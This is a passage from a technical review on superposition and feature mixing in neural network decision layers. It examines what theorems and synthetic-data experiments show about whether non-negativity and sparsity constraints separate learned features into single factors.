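If there are more factors than features, no change of basis can give each factor a feature of its own. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more factors than it has dimensions. Their toy model has $n$ factors with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model assigns each factor a direction $u_i$ in a space with only $m < n$ dimensions, adds the directions up, and tries to read every factor back:

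$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i u_i, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \operatorname{ReLU}(u_j^\top h + b_j).$$

Training sets the directions and the constants $b_j$ to minimize the squared errors, weighted by each factor's importance. If two factors' directions aren't perpendicular, the presence of one factor disturbs the readout of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

The simplest case has two factors in one dimension, with $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the readouts are $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one factor is present, both readouts are exact, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. If both are present, with values 0.8 and 0.3, the readouts are 0.5 and 0. When each factor is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, this error affects only 1% of inputs. If only the first factor were stored, the second would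 be wrong in 10% of inputs. When both factors are always present, superposition gives errors on every input.

As expected, when a model had two dimensions for five factors and the data contained no zeros, it gave the two most important factors a dimension each and dropped the rest. When factors were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more factors than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also varied importance and sparsity for two factors in one dimension, training ten models at each setting. The outcome changed abruptly between ignoring the less useful factor, sharing the dimension and giving one factor the whole dimension, as their calculations had predicted.

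It is less clear how far this applies to a decision layer, because no ReLU follows it to filter interference out of each logit. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare readouts for two factors that share one dimension. As the factors become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each factor's variation unexplained. A classifier might tolerate these errors, since it only has to rank the classes correctly. But the toy model is trained to reconstruct every factor, which classification doesn't require, and Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

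*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines superposition with recovery up to a linear map by proposing that a classifier's features are a linear function of a much larger number of sparse factors. As evidence, the paper adds a vision network's features for a picture of an elephant to those for a pink ball, and gets approximately the features for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the pattern. Features would also add up like this if there were fewer factors than features, so the examples don't show that there are more. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues doesn't cover the case of more factors than features, because it assumes equal numbers of each.

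### Mixing by chance

Random starting weights may leave a network with mixed features even when it has enough neurons for all the concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes this result to Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that initialization can place a neuron near several concepts. If a feature starts out slightly sensitive to both fur and snow, training may strengthen both responses, and the classification loss does not penalize the mixture as long as the weights can compensate for it.

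Suppose that training assigns each of $k$ factors to one of $D$ features at random. The expected number of pairs that share a feature is then $k(k-1)/(2D)$, which is almost ten for 200 factors and 2,048 features. Doubling the number of features would only halve it. Real training doesn't assign factors at random, so this rough calculation is only meant to illustrate that having spare features doesn't prevent factors from sharing one.

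Some of the structure in trained networks may come from the starting weights, though Bleher's quadrant networks are only slight evidence of this. He recorded which groups of neurons changed together when he suppressed others. Trained networks had far more of these groups than networks he built by hand (up to 365, compared with at most 23), but untrained networks with random weights had about as many as the trained ones. He was measuring how neurons depend on each other, which isn't the same as mixing.

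### Telling the explanations apart

Mixed responses alone are not enough to identify their cause. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can mix every neuron while the factors' directions remain perpendicular, without any superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for favourable film reviews and the 30% most active for unfavourable ones, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. Random sets would overlap by 30%. Any of the three explanations could account for the excess, and so could vocabulary that the two kinds of review share.

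The explanations imply different results when the network or the data changes. If superposition is the cause, mixing should increase as factors become sparser and largely disappear once the layer has room for every useful factor. If chance is the cause, mixing should persist even when the layer has more room than it needs, decline slowly as the layer gets wider, and involve different pairs of factors each time the network is retrained from new starting weights. If the freedom to change basis is the whole explanation, a single invertible matrix should recover every factor without interference, and a constraint that favours particular axes should reduce mixing without any extra features.

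Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly in small models. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the effect of sparsity in their toy model, but not in the decision layer of an image classifier. Lecomte and colleagues support the prediction that mixing can occur even when there are enough features for each factor to have its own. Roeder and colleagues and Reizinger and colleagues confirmed that linear maps connect networks to each other and, under favourable conditions, to the true factors, but they didn't measure how many factors each feature responds to. The prediction about constraints bears most directly on non-negativity and sparsity. Even a constraint that removes every rotation couldn't give each factor its own feature if there are more factors than features. That would require a larger set of features, which sparse autoencoders try to provide.

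## What has been proved about non-negativity and sparsity

Training determines a classifier's features at best up to an invertible matrix $A$. A constraint separates the features if it rules out every $A$ except those that only reorder and rescale them. Neither non-negativity nor sparsity does this for all data. Each known theorem adds an assumption about how the factors vary or how the labels depend on them. Results that seem to contradict each other usually differ in that assumption.

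### Non-negative features at the lowest energy

Penalties on squared features and weights don't determine how the features are rotated, and a ReLU excludes only the rotations that would make a feature negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, show that combining the penalties with non-negativity can exclude every rotation that mixes factors. They were thinking of neurons in the brain, which can't fire at a negative rate and use energy when they fire. They measure this energy as the average sum of the squared features, $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$.

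Suppose that two independent factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each vary uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Rotating them gives the mixed features $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ and $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$. The first falls to $-1.4$ when $e_1 = -1$ and $e_2 = 1$, and the second has the same minimum, so we must add 1.4 to each to keep it non-negative. The energy of a feature is its variance plus its squared mean, which is $\tfrac13 + 1.96$ for each mixed feature, or about 4.59 for the pair. The unmixed features $e_1 + 1$ and $e_2 + 1$ have the same variance but an added constant of only 1 each, so the pair's energy is about 2.67.

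Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to any number of features and factors. The factors are independent, with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. Each feature is a linear function of them, $z_j = \sum_k M_{jk} e_k + \beta_j$. Because independent factors can all reach their extremes at once, the sum falls as low as $-a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$, and the constant $\beta_j$ has to make up for that. With the smallest constants that suffice, the energy is

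$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = (\sigma^2 + a^2)\sum_{j,k} M_{jk}^2 \;+\; a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}| .$$

The first term depends only on the total variance of the features. For a fixed total variance, the energy is lowest when the second term is zero, which happens exactly when no feature responds to two factors. For the rotated pair above, the second term is 1.92, which is the whole difference between 4.59 and 2.67.

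However, a fixed variance is a weak requirement. The proof gives an optimal solution in which one feature tracks one factor and all the other features stay at zero. This counts as disentangled, but a classifier with these features would have no information about the other factors.

Theorem 2 prevents this by requiring that a linear layer with weights $W$ can compute a set of outputs $y = Be$ from the features without error, where $B$ describes how the outputs depend on the factors $e$. The columns of $B$ must be perpendicular and have the same length $s$, and the sum of the squared weights must equal a fixed number $K$. Without the condition on the weights, one could bring the energy close to zero by repeatedly halving all the features and doubling all the weights.

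The proof uses the fact that small features need large weights. Since $WM = B$, the weights have to undo $M$. If $M$ has singular values $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, which measure how much it stretches different directions, the sum of the squared weights is at least $s^2 \sum_i 1/\lambda_i^2$. The sum of the squared entries of $M$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the product of $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ and $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i^2$ is never less than $k^2$. The energy is therefore at least

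$$(\sigma^2 + a^2)\,\frac{k^2 s^2}{K} \;+\; a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}| .$$

Unmixed features can reach the first term exactly while keeping the second at zero, so every lowest-energy solution is unmixed. Every factor also has at least one feature, because the layer couldn't compute the outputs without it.

Suppose fur and snow each vary uniformly between 0 and 2, with one output for fur (husky) and one for snow (ski slope). The unmixed features have energy 2.67 and squared weights that sum to 2. The mixed features, $\text{fur} + \text{snow}$ and $\text{snow}$, have energy 6 and squared weights that sum to 3. Scaling the weights down until their squares also sum to 2 raises the energy to 9. The theorem therefore excludes the mixed layer, even though all its features are non-negative.

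The theorem doesn't limit the number of features per factor. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a feature, each with half the activity and half the weights, give the same outputs for the same energy. A layer could thus satisfy the theorem and still use a thousand features per class, so removing the mixing within features doesn't shorten explanations.

The condition on $B$ holds approximately if $B$ has random entries and there are many more outputs than factors. But in an ImageNet classifier, fur probably affects far more classes than snow does, so their columns would have different lengths. For a general $B$, Whittington and colleagues offer only the intuition that non-negativity always favours separation but may conflict with keeping the weights small. They expect the factors to separate when the penalty on weights is weak.

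### The correction to Theorem 2

Theorem 2, as published at a conference in 2023, is false because it does not require the features to be linear functions of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and Whittington and colleagues have since corrected the theorem and added a counterexample.

The counterexample has four features for two factors that vary uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Let $u = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, and take the features

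$$\operatorname{ReLU}(u), \quad \operatorname{ReLU}(-u), \quad \operatorname{ReLU}(v), \quad \operatorname{ReLU}(-v).$$

Subtracting the second feature from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$, so a linear layer can still compute any linear output. Every feature responds to both factors. None needs an added constant, because one feature in each pair represents the positive values and the other represents the negative ones. Their energy is $\tfrac23$, half the $\tfrac43$ of the best linear features with the same sum of squared weights. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no non-negative features, linear or not, can have lower energy with that sum of squared weights.

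That calculation doesn't depend on the 45-degree rotation. If we replace $u$ and $v$ by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the features are unmixed, but their energy is again $\tfrac23$ and the weights are just as large. Once features may come in such pairs, non-negativity and low energy no longer favour unmixed features over rotated ones. This exception matters for decision layers because a network that applies a ReLU just before its last layer can easily compute such pairs. The corrected theorem doesn't apply to such networks, and the evidence of Whittington and colleagues for them comes from simulations.

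### Range and independence

The proofs use independence to keep the factors uncorrelated, which simplifies the variances, and to guarantee that the factors can reach their extremes together. Mixing raises the energy because of those joint extremes. If huskies with very thick fur never appeared in deep snow, a feature that added fur thickness and snow depth would have a smaller range, and mixing would raise the energy less. It can even lower the energy. If $|e_1| + |e_2|$ never exceeds 1 and the pair is uniform over this diamond, the unmixed features still need constants of 1, and their energy is 2.33. Mixing them with a 45-degree rotation lowers the constants to 0.71 and the energy to 1.33.

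Correlation alone doesn't have this effect. A rotation leaves $\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$ unchanged whatever the correlation, so two rotations can differ in energy only through their constants, which depend on the most extreme combinations in the data. Even if fur and snow usually rise and fall together, every mixing rotation takes more energy than keeping them separate if the data include images with much of both, images with neither, and rare images with much of either one and none of the other. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) find that linear autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input, separate factors whose joint range is sufficiently spread out, even if the factors aren't independent.

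For a classifier, which combinations of factors occur at all therefore matters more than how often they occur together. The training data would have to include rare combinations, and these would have to influence training enough to keep the features non-negative on them.

### Features that stand for classes

Whittington and colleagues prove a separate theorem for the case where exactly one category is present at a time. Non-negative features represent each category as a vector, from which a linear layer has to recover the category. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the energy is lowest if these vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no feature is active in both, so at the lowest energy each feature responds to at most one category.

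If the categories are the labels of a classifier, this theorem leads to husky detectors and wolf detectors. A husky detector may combine everything that helps to recognize a husky, such as fur and snow, so the theorem separates the classes but not the features within a class.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for contrastive learning, in which the categories are latent classes that nobody has labelled. A latent class could be a particular breed of dog or type of car. The theory assumes that the two copies of an image used in training behave like independent draws from one latent class. The network has non-negative features $f(x)$ and minimizes

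$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x^+$ comes from the same latent class as $x$, and $x^-$ is an unrelated image. Without the constraint, the solution could be any rotation of the features.

Expanding the square shows that this is NMF in disguise. Up to a constant, the loss is the squared error in approximating a matrix with one row and one column per possible image, whose entries are

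$$\frac{P(x, x')}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(x')}} \approx \sqrt{P(x)}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\,\sqrt{P(x')} .$$

Here $P(x, x')$ is the probability that training pairs $x$ with $x'$. With as many features as latent classes, the approximation is exact for

$$f_c(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}} .$$

Each feature is then the probability that the image belongs to one latent class, divided by a constant. If most images clearly belong to one class, most features are near zero for a typical image. So sparse activations follow from the theorem, which doesn't assume them.

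This solution is unique, apart from the order of the features, if every latent class has at least one image that belongs to it with certainty. Any other exact solution would have to be a rotation of this one. On an image that belongs only to class $c$, a single original feature is active, so the rotated features are proportional to row $c$ of the rotation matrix. The rotated features must be non-negative, so that row must be too. Since every class has such an image, the whole matrix is non-negative. Its rows are also perpendicular, and perpendicular non-negative rows can't have non-zero entries in the same column, so the matrix can only reorder the features.

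The argument also works when there are more features than latent classes. The rows still can't overlap, so each feature tracks at most one class, although several features may track the same one. With fewer features than classes, this is not guaranteed.

To test the assumption about pure images, Wang and colleagues counted active features in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 70% of the images activated fewer than 20 features, and the lowest count was two, for 16 images. They conclude that the assumption is approximately true. But an image that belongs to one latent class with certainty should activate exactly one feature, unless several features track the same class. The counts are also of learned features, which can't be checked against the true latent classes because nobody knows what those are.

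A larger difficulty is that latent classes are mutually exclusive, with probabilities that add up to one, while an image can have both fur and snow. "Husky in snow" and "husky on grass" could be two latent classes, and a feature for the first would respond to fur and snow together. That feature would still mix two factors, even though it corresponds to a single class.

Finer classes make it more plausible that the two copies of an image are independent draws from the same class. Wang and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, every original photograph is its own latent class. The theorem would then require as many features as there are photographs, and each feature would respond only to one photograph and its altered copies.

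The features in the theorem would suit a simple decision layer. If every label is a group of latent classes and no latent class belongs to two labels, Wang and colleagues show that a layer can give weight $\sqrt{P(c)}$ to the latent classes in a label and zero to all others. Its score for the label is then

$$\sum_{c \text{ in label}} \sqrt{P(c)}\;\frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}} = P(\text{label} \mid x),$$

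so choosing the highest score gives the best possible predictions. The weights are non-negative and sparse, and every contribution is a probability. But the scores are already probabilities and don't pass through a softmax. Training an ordinary decision layer with cross-entropy would generally give different weights.

### Sparse predictors for many tasks

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, rely on sparse weights and allow features of either sign. They consider many prediction tasks that share one feature extractor, each with its own linear predictor, which acts as a decision layer. They assume that each task depends on only some of the factors and that different tasks depend on different ones. Theorem 3.1 states that, under these assumptions, the learned features match the factors up to order and scale if the extractor and predictors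 fit the data perfectly and no predictor uses more features than the number of factors its task depends on.

The factors only have to vary enough that no weighted sum of them is always zero. They don't have to be independent, and the input doesn't have to be recoverable from them. The theorem's conditions on the tasks are more demanding.

The fur and snow example shows the effect of these conditions. For each pair of features, the table gives the total number of non-zero weights that two tasks need.

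| What the two tasks depend on | Features fur; snow | Features fur + snow; snow |
|---|---|---|
| Fur; snow | 2 | 3 |
| Unequal amounts of fur and snow; snow | 3 | 3 |
| Equal amounts of fur and snow; snow | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, sparsity rules out the mixed features because a task that depends on fur alone has to subtract snow. In the second row, no task uses fur without snow, and the two pairs are equally sparse. In the last row, the mixed pair is sparser because one of its features happens to match a task exactly.

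Lachapelle and colleagues exclude the second case by requiring that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the other factors. They exclude the third case by requiring the tasks' weights to vary continuously, so that exact coincidences have probability zero.

The proof starts from recovery up to a linear map, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, so the factors are $f = L\hat z$, where $\hat z$ are the learned features and $L$ is an invertible matrix. A task with weights $w$ on the factors then has weights $wL$ on the learned features. Let $N_i$ be the set of factors that can't be computed without feature $i$, which are those whose row of $L$ has a non-zero entry in column $i$. A task that uses any factor in $N_i$ also uses feature $i$, unless the factors' contributions to the weight on that feature cancel exactly.

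Because $L$ is invertible, we can pair each factor with a different feature needed to compute it. Each feature then appears in at least as many tasks as its partner factor. The sparsity constraint doesn't allow the features' total number of appearances to exceed the factors' total, so each feature must appear in exactly the same tasks as its partner. A task that doesn't use fur therefore can't use fur's partner feature, and the partner's set $N_i$ contains none of that task's factors. Since the tasks without fur cover every other factor, $N_i$ contains only fur. The same holds for every factor, so $L$ only reorders and rescales.

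An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't fit this theorem well. If we treat it as one task, there is only one set of used features, which contains every feature that any of the 1,000 classes uses. We could instead treat each class as a task, but the theorem assumes infinitely many tasks with continuously varying weights. Lachapelle and colleagues give a numerical example of what can go wrong with a finite set of possible weights. Their theorem also requires that the predicted probabilities determine the logits. With a softmax, they don't unless we fix one of the logits.

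The feature extractor must also be free to change. Wong and colleagues refit only the last layer, so the theorem can't show that their features separate. It instead supports training the features so that sparse predictors work well. Searching over all possible sets of used features is infeasible, so Lachapelle and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty on the size of the weights. They also suggest normalizing the features, because otherwise training could make the weights arbitrarily small by making the features large.

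For fixed features, they prove something closer to the converse. Without a sparsity constraint, a change of basis doesn't affect the best-fitting predictions. With the constraint, unmixed features lose no accuracy if the task is sparse, but mixed features may need more weights than the constraint allows, so a sparse layer on top of them may be less accurate. This happened in the husky example, where the logit could use only one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ and so also depended on snow.

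### When sparsity favours mixing

Whittington and colleagues title an appendix "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement", which seems to contradict Lachapelle and colleagues. Whether the two conflict depends on what is sparse and how the factors behave.

Whittington and colleagues mainly discuss sparse activations, which they encourage by penalizing the absolute values of the features. Their factors are uniform and independent, so they are almost never zero. The table compares the penalty for two factors between $-1$ and $1$ with the penalty for the same factors rotated by 45 degrees, allowing negative features. Each factor is independently present in a given share of inputs and zero in the rest.

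| Share of inputs in which each factor is present | Average penalty, unmixed | Average penalty, rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

When both factors are always present, the sparsity penalty favours the mixed features, as Whittington and colleagues found. Once each factor is absent from more than about 12% of inputs, it favours the unmixed ones. This is because an input with a single factor activates one unmixed feature but two mixed ones, and such inputs become more common as the factors become sparser. Whittington and colleagues also report that a sparsity penalty separated categories when each input belonged to only one.

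Whittington and colleagues also tried a penalty that favours sparse weights, and it did not separate the factors either. This is closer to the setting of Lachapelle and colleagues, but the tasks were different, because Whittington and colleagues generated each of six outputs as a random weighted sum of all six factors. With unmixed features, the last layer would need 36 weights. If each feature copied one output, the layer would need only six weights, but the features would mix all the factors. For outputs like these, sparse weights in the last layer favour mixing, as in the last row of the table for fur and snow.

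Whether an image classifier meets the conditions of Lachapelle and colleagues therefore depends on its classes and has to be checked empirically. Perhaps few classes depend on snow, which would help meet the conditions. But many animal classes depend on fur, ears and eyes together, and if no class uses one without the others, sparse weights do not push the network to separate them.

### Non-negative weights under a softmax

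Non-negative weights in the decision layer have an additional problem, which affects every classifier with a softmax. Choose any number $\delta_i$ for each feature and add it to that feature's weight for every class. The new logits are

$$s_c' = b_c + \sum_i (w_{ci} + \delta_i)\, z_i = s_c + \sum_i \delta_i z_i .$$

The added sum may vary from image to image, but it is the same for all classes, so the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. If $-\delta_i$ is the lowest weight that feature $i$ has for any class, all the new weights are zero or higher.

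Any decision layer with a softmax thus has an exact equivalent with non-negative weights and the same features. If the features come out of a ReLU, every contribution is non-negative too. Constraining the signs of the weights therefore can't exclude any set of features, however mixed. The earlier layer with husky at $z_1$ and wolf at $z_2$ is an example.

Wang and colleagues suggest that passing both the features and the class weights through a ReLU eliminates rotation symmetry in ordinary supervised training. The ReLU on the features excludes some rotations, but by this argument the ReLU on the weights excludes none. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't support this suggestion, because it applies to a different loss, which depends on the products of features themselves and not just on differences between logits.

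The constraint has an effect only if something, such as a sparsity requirement, penalizes the shift. Suppose a feature has weight $-1$ for one of 1,000 classes and weight 0 for the others. The equivalent non-negative layer gives it weight 0 for that class and weight 1 for the other 999. A penalty on non-zero weights would strongly discourage this, so non-negativity and sparsity together restrict the layer much more than either does alone. A penalty on squared weights has a similar effect, since the sum of squares rises from 1 to 999.

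A different output function would also change the result. If the layer divides each score by the sum of all the scores instead of using a softmax, adding the same amount to every score makes the probabilities more equal. Because this shift changes the predictions, requiring non-negative weights becomes a real restriction.

### The guarantee for the Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer

Hu and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee that their Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer (BNDL) achieves disentangled learning. BNDL treats the features and weights as uncertain non-negative quantities, and it treats classification as the factorization of a label matrix $Y$. This matrix has one row per image and one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the limit of zero uncertainty, they write the model as $Y = \Theta\Phi$, where $\Theta$ holds the features of every image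 and $\Phi$ holds the weights.

Their guarantee draws on Nicolas Gillis and Róbert Rajkó (2023), who ask in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* when the data determine some of the factors in an exact NMF, even if they don't determine all of them. One form of the result is easy to state for labels. Suppose that the number of features equals the rank of $Y$, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Feature $k$ is then determined up to scale if two conditions hold:

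- At least one class has a non-zero weight on feature $k$ and on no other feature.
- The images on which feature $k$ is zero vary enough in the remaining features that no weighted sum of those features is zero on all of them.

The first condition makes the label column of that class a multiple of feature $k$. In any other exact factorization, this column must be a sum of non-negative features. On images where the column is zero, every feature in the sum must also be zero, because non-negative terms cannot cancel. Because the number of features equals the rank, the new features are linear combinations of the old ones. By the second condition, the only such combinations that are zero on all those images are multiples of feature $k$, so every feature in the sum is a multiple of feature $k$. Non-negativity therefore recovers feature $k$ up to scale.

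The following check of whether BNDL meets these conditions comes from neither paper. If every class occurs in the data, the rank of $Y$ is the number of classes. Hu and colleagues test BNDL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and in general the number of features differs from the number of classes. If there are fewer features than classes, no exact factorization exists.

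With more features than classes, the labels leave a great deal undetermined. Take a feature that is 1 for every husky and 0 for everything else, and split it into two:

$$\theta_1(x) = \alpha(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a husky}], \qquad \theta_2(x) = \big(1 - \alpha(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a husky}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Give both features weight 1 for husky and 0 for all other classes. The factorization is exact for any function $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, whether it depends on snow, the time of day or some mixture of the two. Every feature and weight is non-negative and the weights are sparse, but the labels say nothing about $\alpha$.

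If the number of features equals the number of classes, $Y = Y \cdot I$ is an exact factorization, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The features are the labels themselves, and each class has weight 1 on its own feature. Both conditions hold, so by the theorem this is the only exact solution up to order and scale. But a feature that equals the label "husky" is active for every husky, regardless of which part of the image identifies it. The theorem guarantees that classes have separate features, which the labels already ensured, but does not show whether fur and snow have separate features.

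If we apply the theorem to the logits instead of the labels, the matrix's rank is still too low when there are more features than classes. When there are fewer, the rank can equal the number of features, but the softmax outputs don't determine the logits, so the data don't give us the matrix to factorize.

The factorization theorem doesn't distinguish the husky detector from its two halves, but BNDL's prior favours the single detector, which still combines every cue for huskies. Hu and colleagues give every weight a Gamma(1, 1) prior and allow the same prior for the features. Its density is $e^{-x}$, so for single best estimates it acts as a penalty on the sum of all features and weights. The softmax shift raises this penalty. The split version of the detector needs a second weight, and its penalty is higher even with the most favourable rescaling of features and weights. Any tendency of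 BNDL to separate fur from snow would have to come from the feature extractor, about which the theorem makes no assumptions.

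## Experiments in which the true factors are known

The strictest test of whether non-negativity and sparsity separate features uses synthetic data. Researchers choose the factors, generate every input from them, and check whether each feature of the trained network responds to exactly one factor. They can't check this with ordinary photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the factors in them. With synthetic data, they can also remove one constraint, or change how the factors vary, and keep everything else the same.

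### Scores for mixing

Most scores start from the mutual information $I(z_i; e_k)$ between feature $z_i$ and factor $e_k$, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the factor, in bits. If half of all images contain fur, a feature that reveals whether fur is present has one bit of mutual information with the fur factor.

Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. For each of $K$ factors, it compares the feature that has the most information about the factor, $z_{(1)}$, with the runner-up, $z_{(2)}$:

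$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; e_k) - I(z_{(2)}; e_k)}{H(e_k)} .$$

The entropy $H(e_k)$ is the most information that any feature could have about the factor. Whittington and colleagues use MIG for one experiment, but for most others they define a mutual information ratio (MIR), which starts from the features instead:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_k I(z_i; e_k)}{\sum_k I(z_i; e_k)}, \qquad \text{MIR} = \frac{\bar r - 1/K}{1 - 1/K} .$$

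Here $\bar r$ is the average of $r_i$ over all active features. MIR is 1 if every active feature is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every active feature is equally informative about all factors.

The table compares the two scores when fur and snow are each present in half of the images, independently of each other.

| $z_1$; $z_2$ | $z_1$ on fur, snow | $z_2$ on fur, snow | MIG | MIR |
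|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur; snow | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fur + snow; snow | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fur; fur | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fur + 2 × snow; always 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, two features encode the same factor. Neither is mixed, so MIR is perfect even though no feature encodes snow. MIG is zero because the two features are equally informative about the factor they share. In the last row, $z_1$ takes a different value for each combination of fur and snow, so it is completely mixed. MIG is still perfect, because no other feature contains information about either factor.

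Whittington and colleagues prefer MIR because their theorem allows any number of features per factor. With two copies of a fur feature and two of a snow feature, no information would be missing and no feature would be mixed, but MIG would still be zero. They don't recommend MIR as a general standard.

The DCI scores, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018, report three properties separately. One first trains a model to predict the factors from the features and records the importance $R_{ik}$ of feature $i$ for factor $k$. The disentanglement of feature $i$ is

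$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik} \log_K P_{ik}, \qquad P_{ik} = \frac{R_{ik}}{\sum_{k'} R_{ik'}},$$

which is 1 if the feature matters for one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, to measure whether a single feature is enough to predict it. Informativeness measures how accurately the features together predict the factors. In the table, the third row would have perfect disentanglement but no information about snow, and the last row would have perfect completeness but no disentanglement.

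### Removing one constraint at a time

Whittington and colleagues generated data from six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. A random rotation mixed the factors to produce six inputs, and random weights mixed them again to produce six target outputs. The researchers then trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 features to predict the outputs from the inputs. They penalized negative features, squared features and squared weights.

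With all three penalties, the hidden layer separated the factors, although no input or output corresponded to a single factor. Removing any one penalty left the features mixed. This fits the theory, which relies on all three. The result also goes slightly beyond the theorem, because six outputs with random weights generally don't meet its condition on how the factors affect the outputs.

Sparsity penalties on the features didn't separate the six factors at any of the several strengths tested. A sparsity penalty did separate categories in one experiment, but its dataset had only six points and no variation within categories.

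The researchers also trained networks with five hidden layers and ReLUs. Every layer separated the factors on the original data, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed each input. The last hidden layer is the closest counterpart to a classifier's features, because its output feeds into a linear layer. The corrected theorem doesn't cover this layer, but the simulations suggest that training can avoid mixed pairs of ReLU features.

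The test with images used Shapes3D, computer-made pictures of an object in a simple room that vary in floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing angle. The network was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a few noisy features and reconstructs the image from them. The baseline was β-VAE, a variant that restricts the information in the features more strongly. Applying a ReLU to the average value of each feature raised the β-VAE's MIG, which is the most direct evidence here for non-negativity. Adding a stronger penalty on the weights generally raised MIG above that of every β-VAE in the test, with good reconstructions.

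A mixed feature can score well on MIG, as the table shows, so a higher MIG doesn't prove less mixing. Whittington and colleagues also generated pictures while varying one feature at a time, and each feature mainly changed one factor.

### Assumptions in place of labels

The VAE receives no labels. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that unlabelled data alone can't determine the true factors. For example, if the true factors are two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian. A model could start from the rotated pair, undo the rotation and then draw the image. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so we couldn't identify the true pair even with more images.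 Separating the factors therefore requires assumptions about the model and the data.

Requiring non-negativity and low energy can separate independent factors with a limited range, because mixing them then raises the energy. Gaussian factors form a round cloud of points, so mixing them by rotation changes almost nothing. Shapes3D is a favourable case because it contains all 480,000 combinations of its factor values, including those at the corners of the range.

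Lachapelle and colleagues rely on labels instead, and assume that each prediction task depends on only some of the factors.

### Sparse predictors

They first tested whether unmixed features are useful, without training any feature extractor. They generated 100 correlated Gaussian factors and a numerical label that depended on a few of them. The unmixed features were the factors themselves, and the mixed features were a random rotation of them. They fitted a Lasso regression and a ridge regression to each set of features. Lasso penalizes the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero, while ridge penalizes their squares.

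When the label depended on 5% of the factors and there were only 25 training examples, Lasso on unmixed features explained more than half of the variation in new labels. Lasso on mixed features and ridge on either kind explained almost none. Lasso reached its best accuracy with 50 examples on unmixed features but needed 150 on mixed ones. Ridge performed equally well on both, because rotating the features doesn't change the sum of squared weights. The advantage of unmixed features shrank when the label depended on more factors.

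The second experiment tested whether sparse predictors can separate features during training. Lachapelle and colleagues used pictures from Shapes3D and generated new tasks continually. Each task used a random subset of the six factors, three on average, gave them random weights and provided 50 labelled images. All tasks shared one feature extractor, but each had its own Lasso predictor.

The features were scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each feature with one factor so that the correlations are as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. When the factors were uncorrelated, features trained with Lasso scored 0.99 and those trained without a penalty scored 0.63. When the correlation between factors was 0.9, Lasso scored 0.96 and ridge 0.79. Unless the penalty was very strong, a linear readout could recover the factors accurately from every method's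 features, so the methods differed in how much their features mixed the factors, not in what information the features contained.

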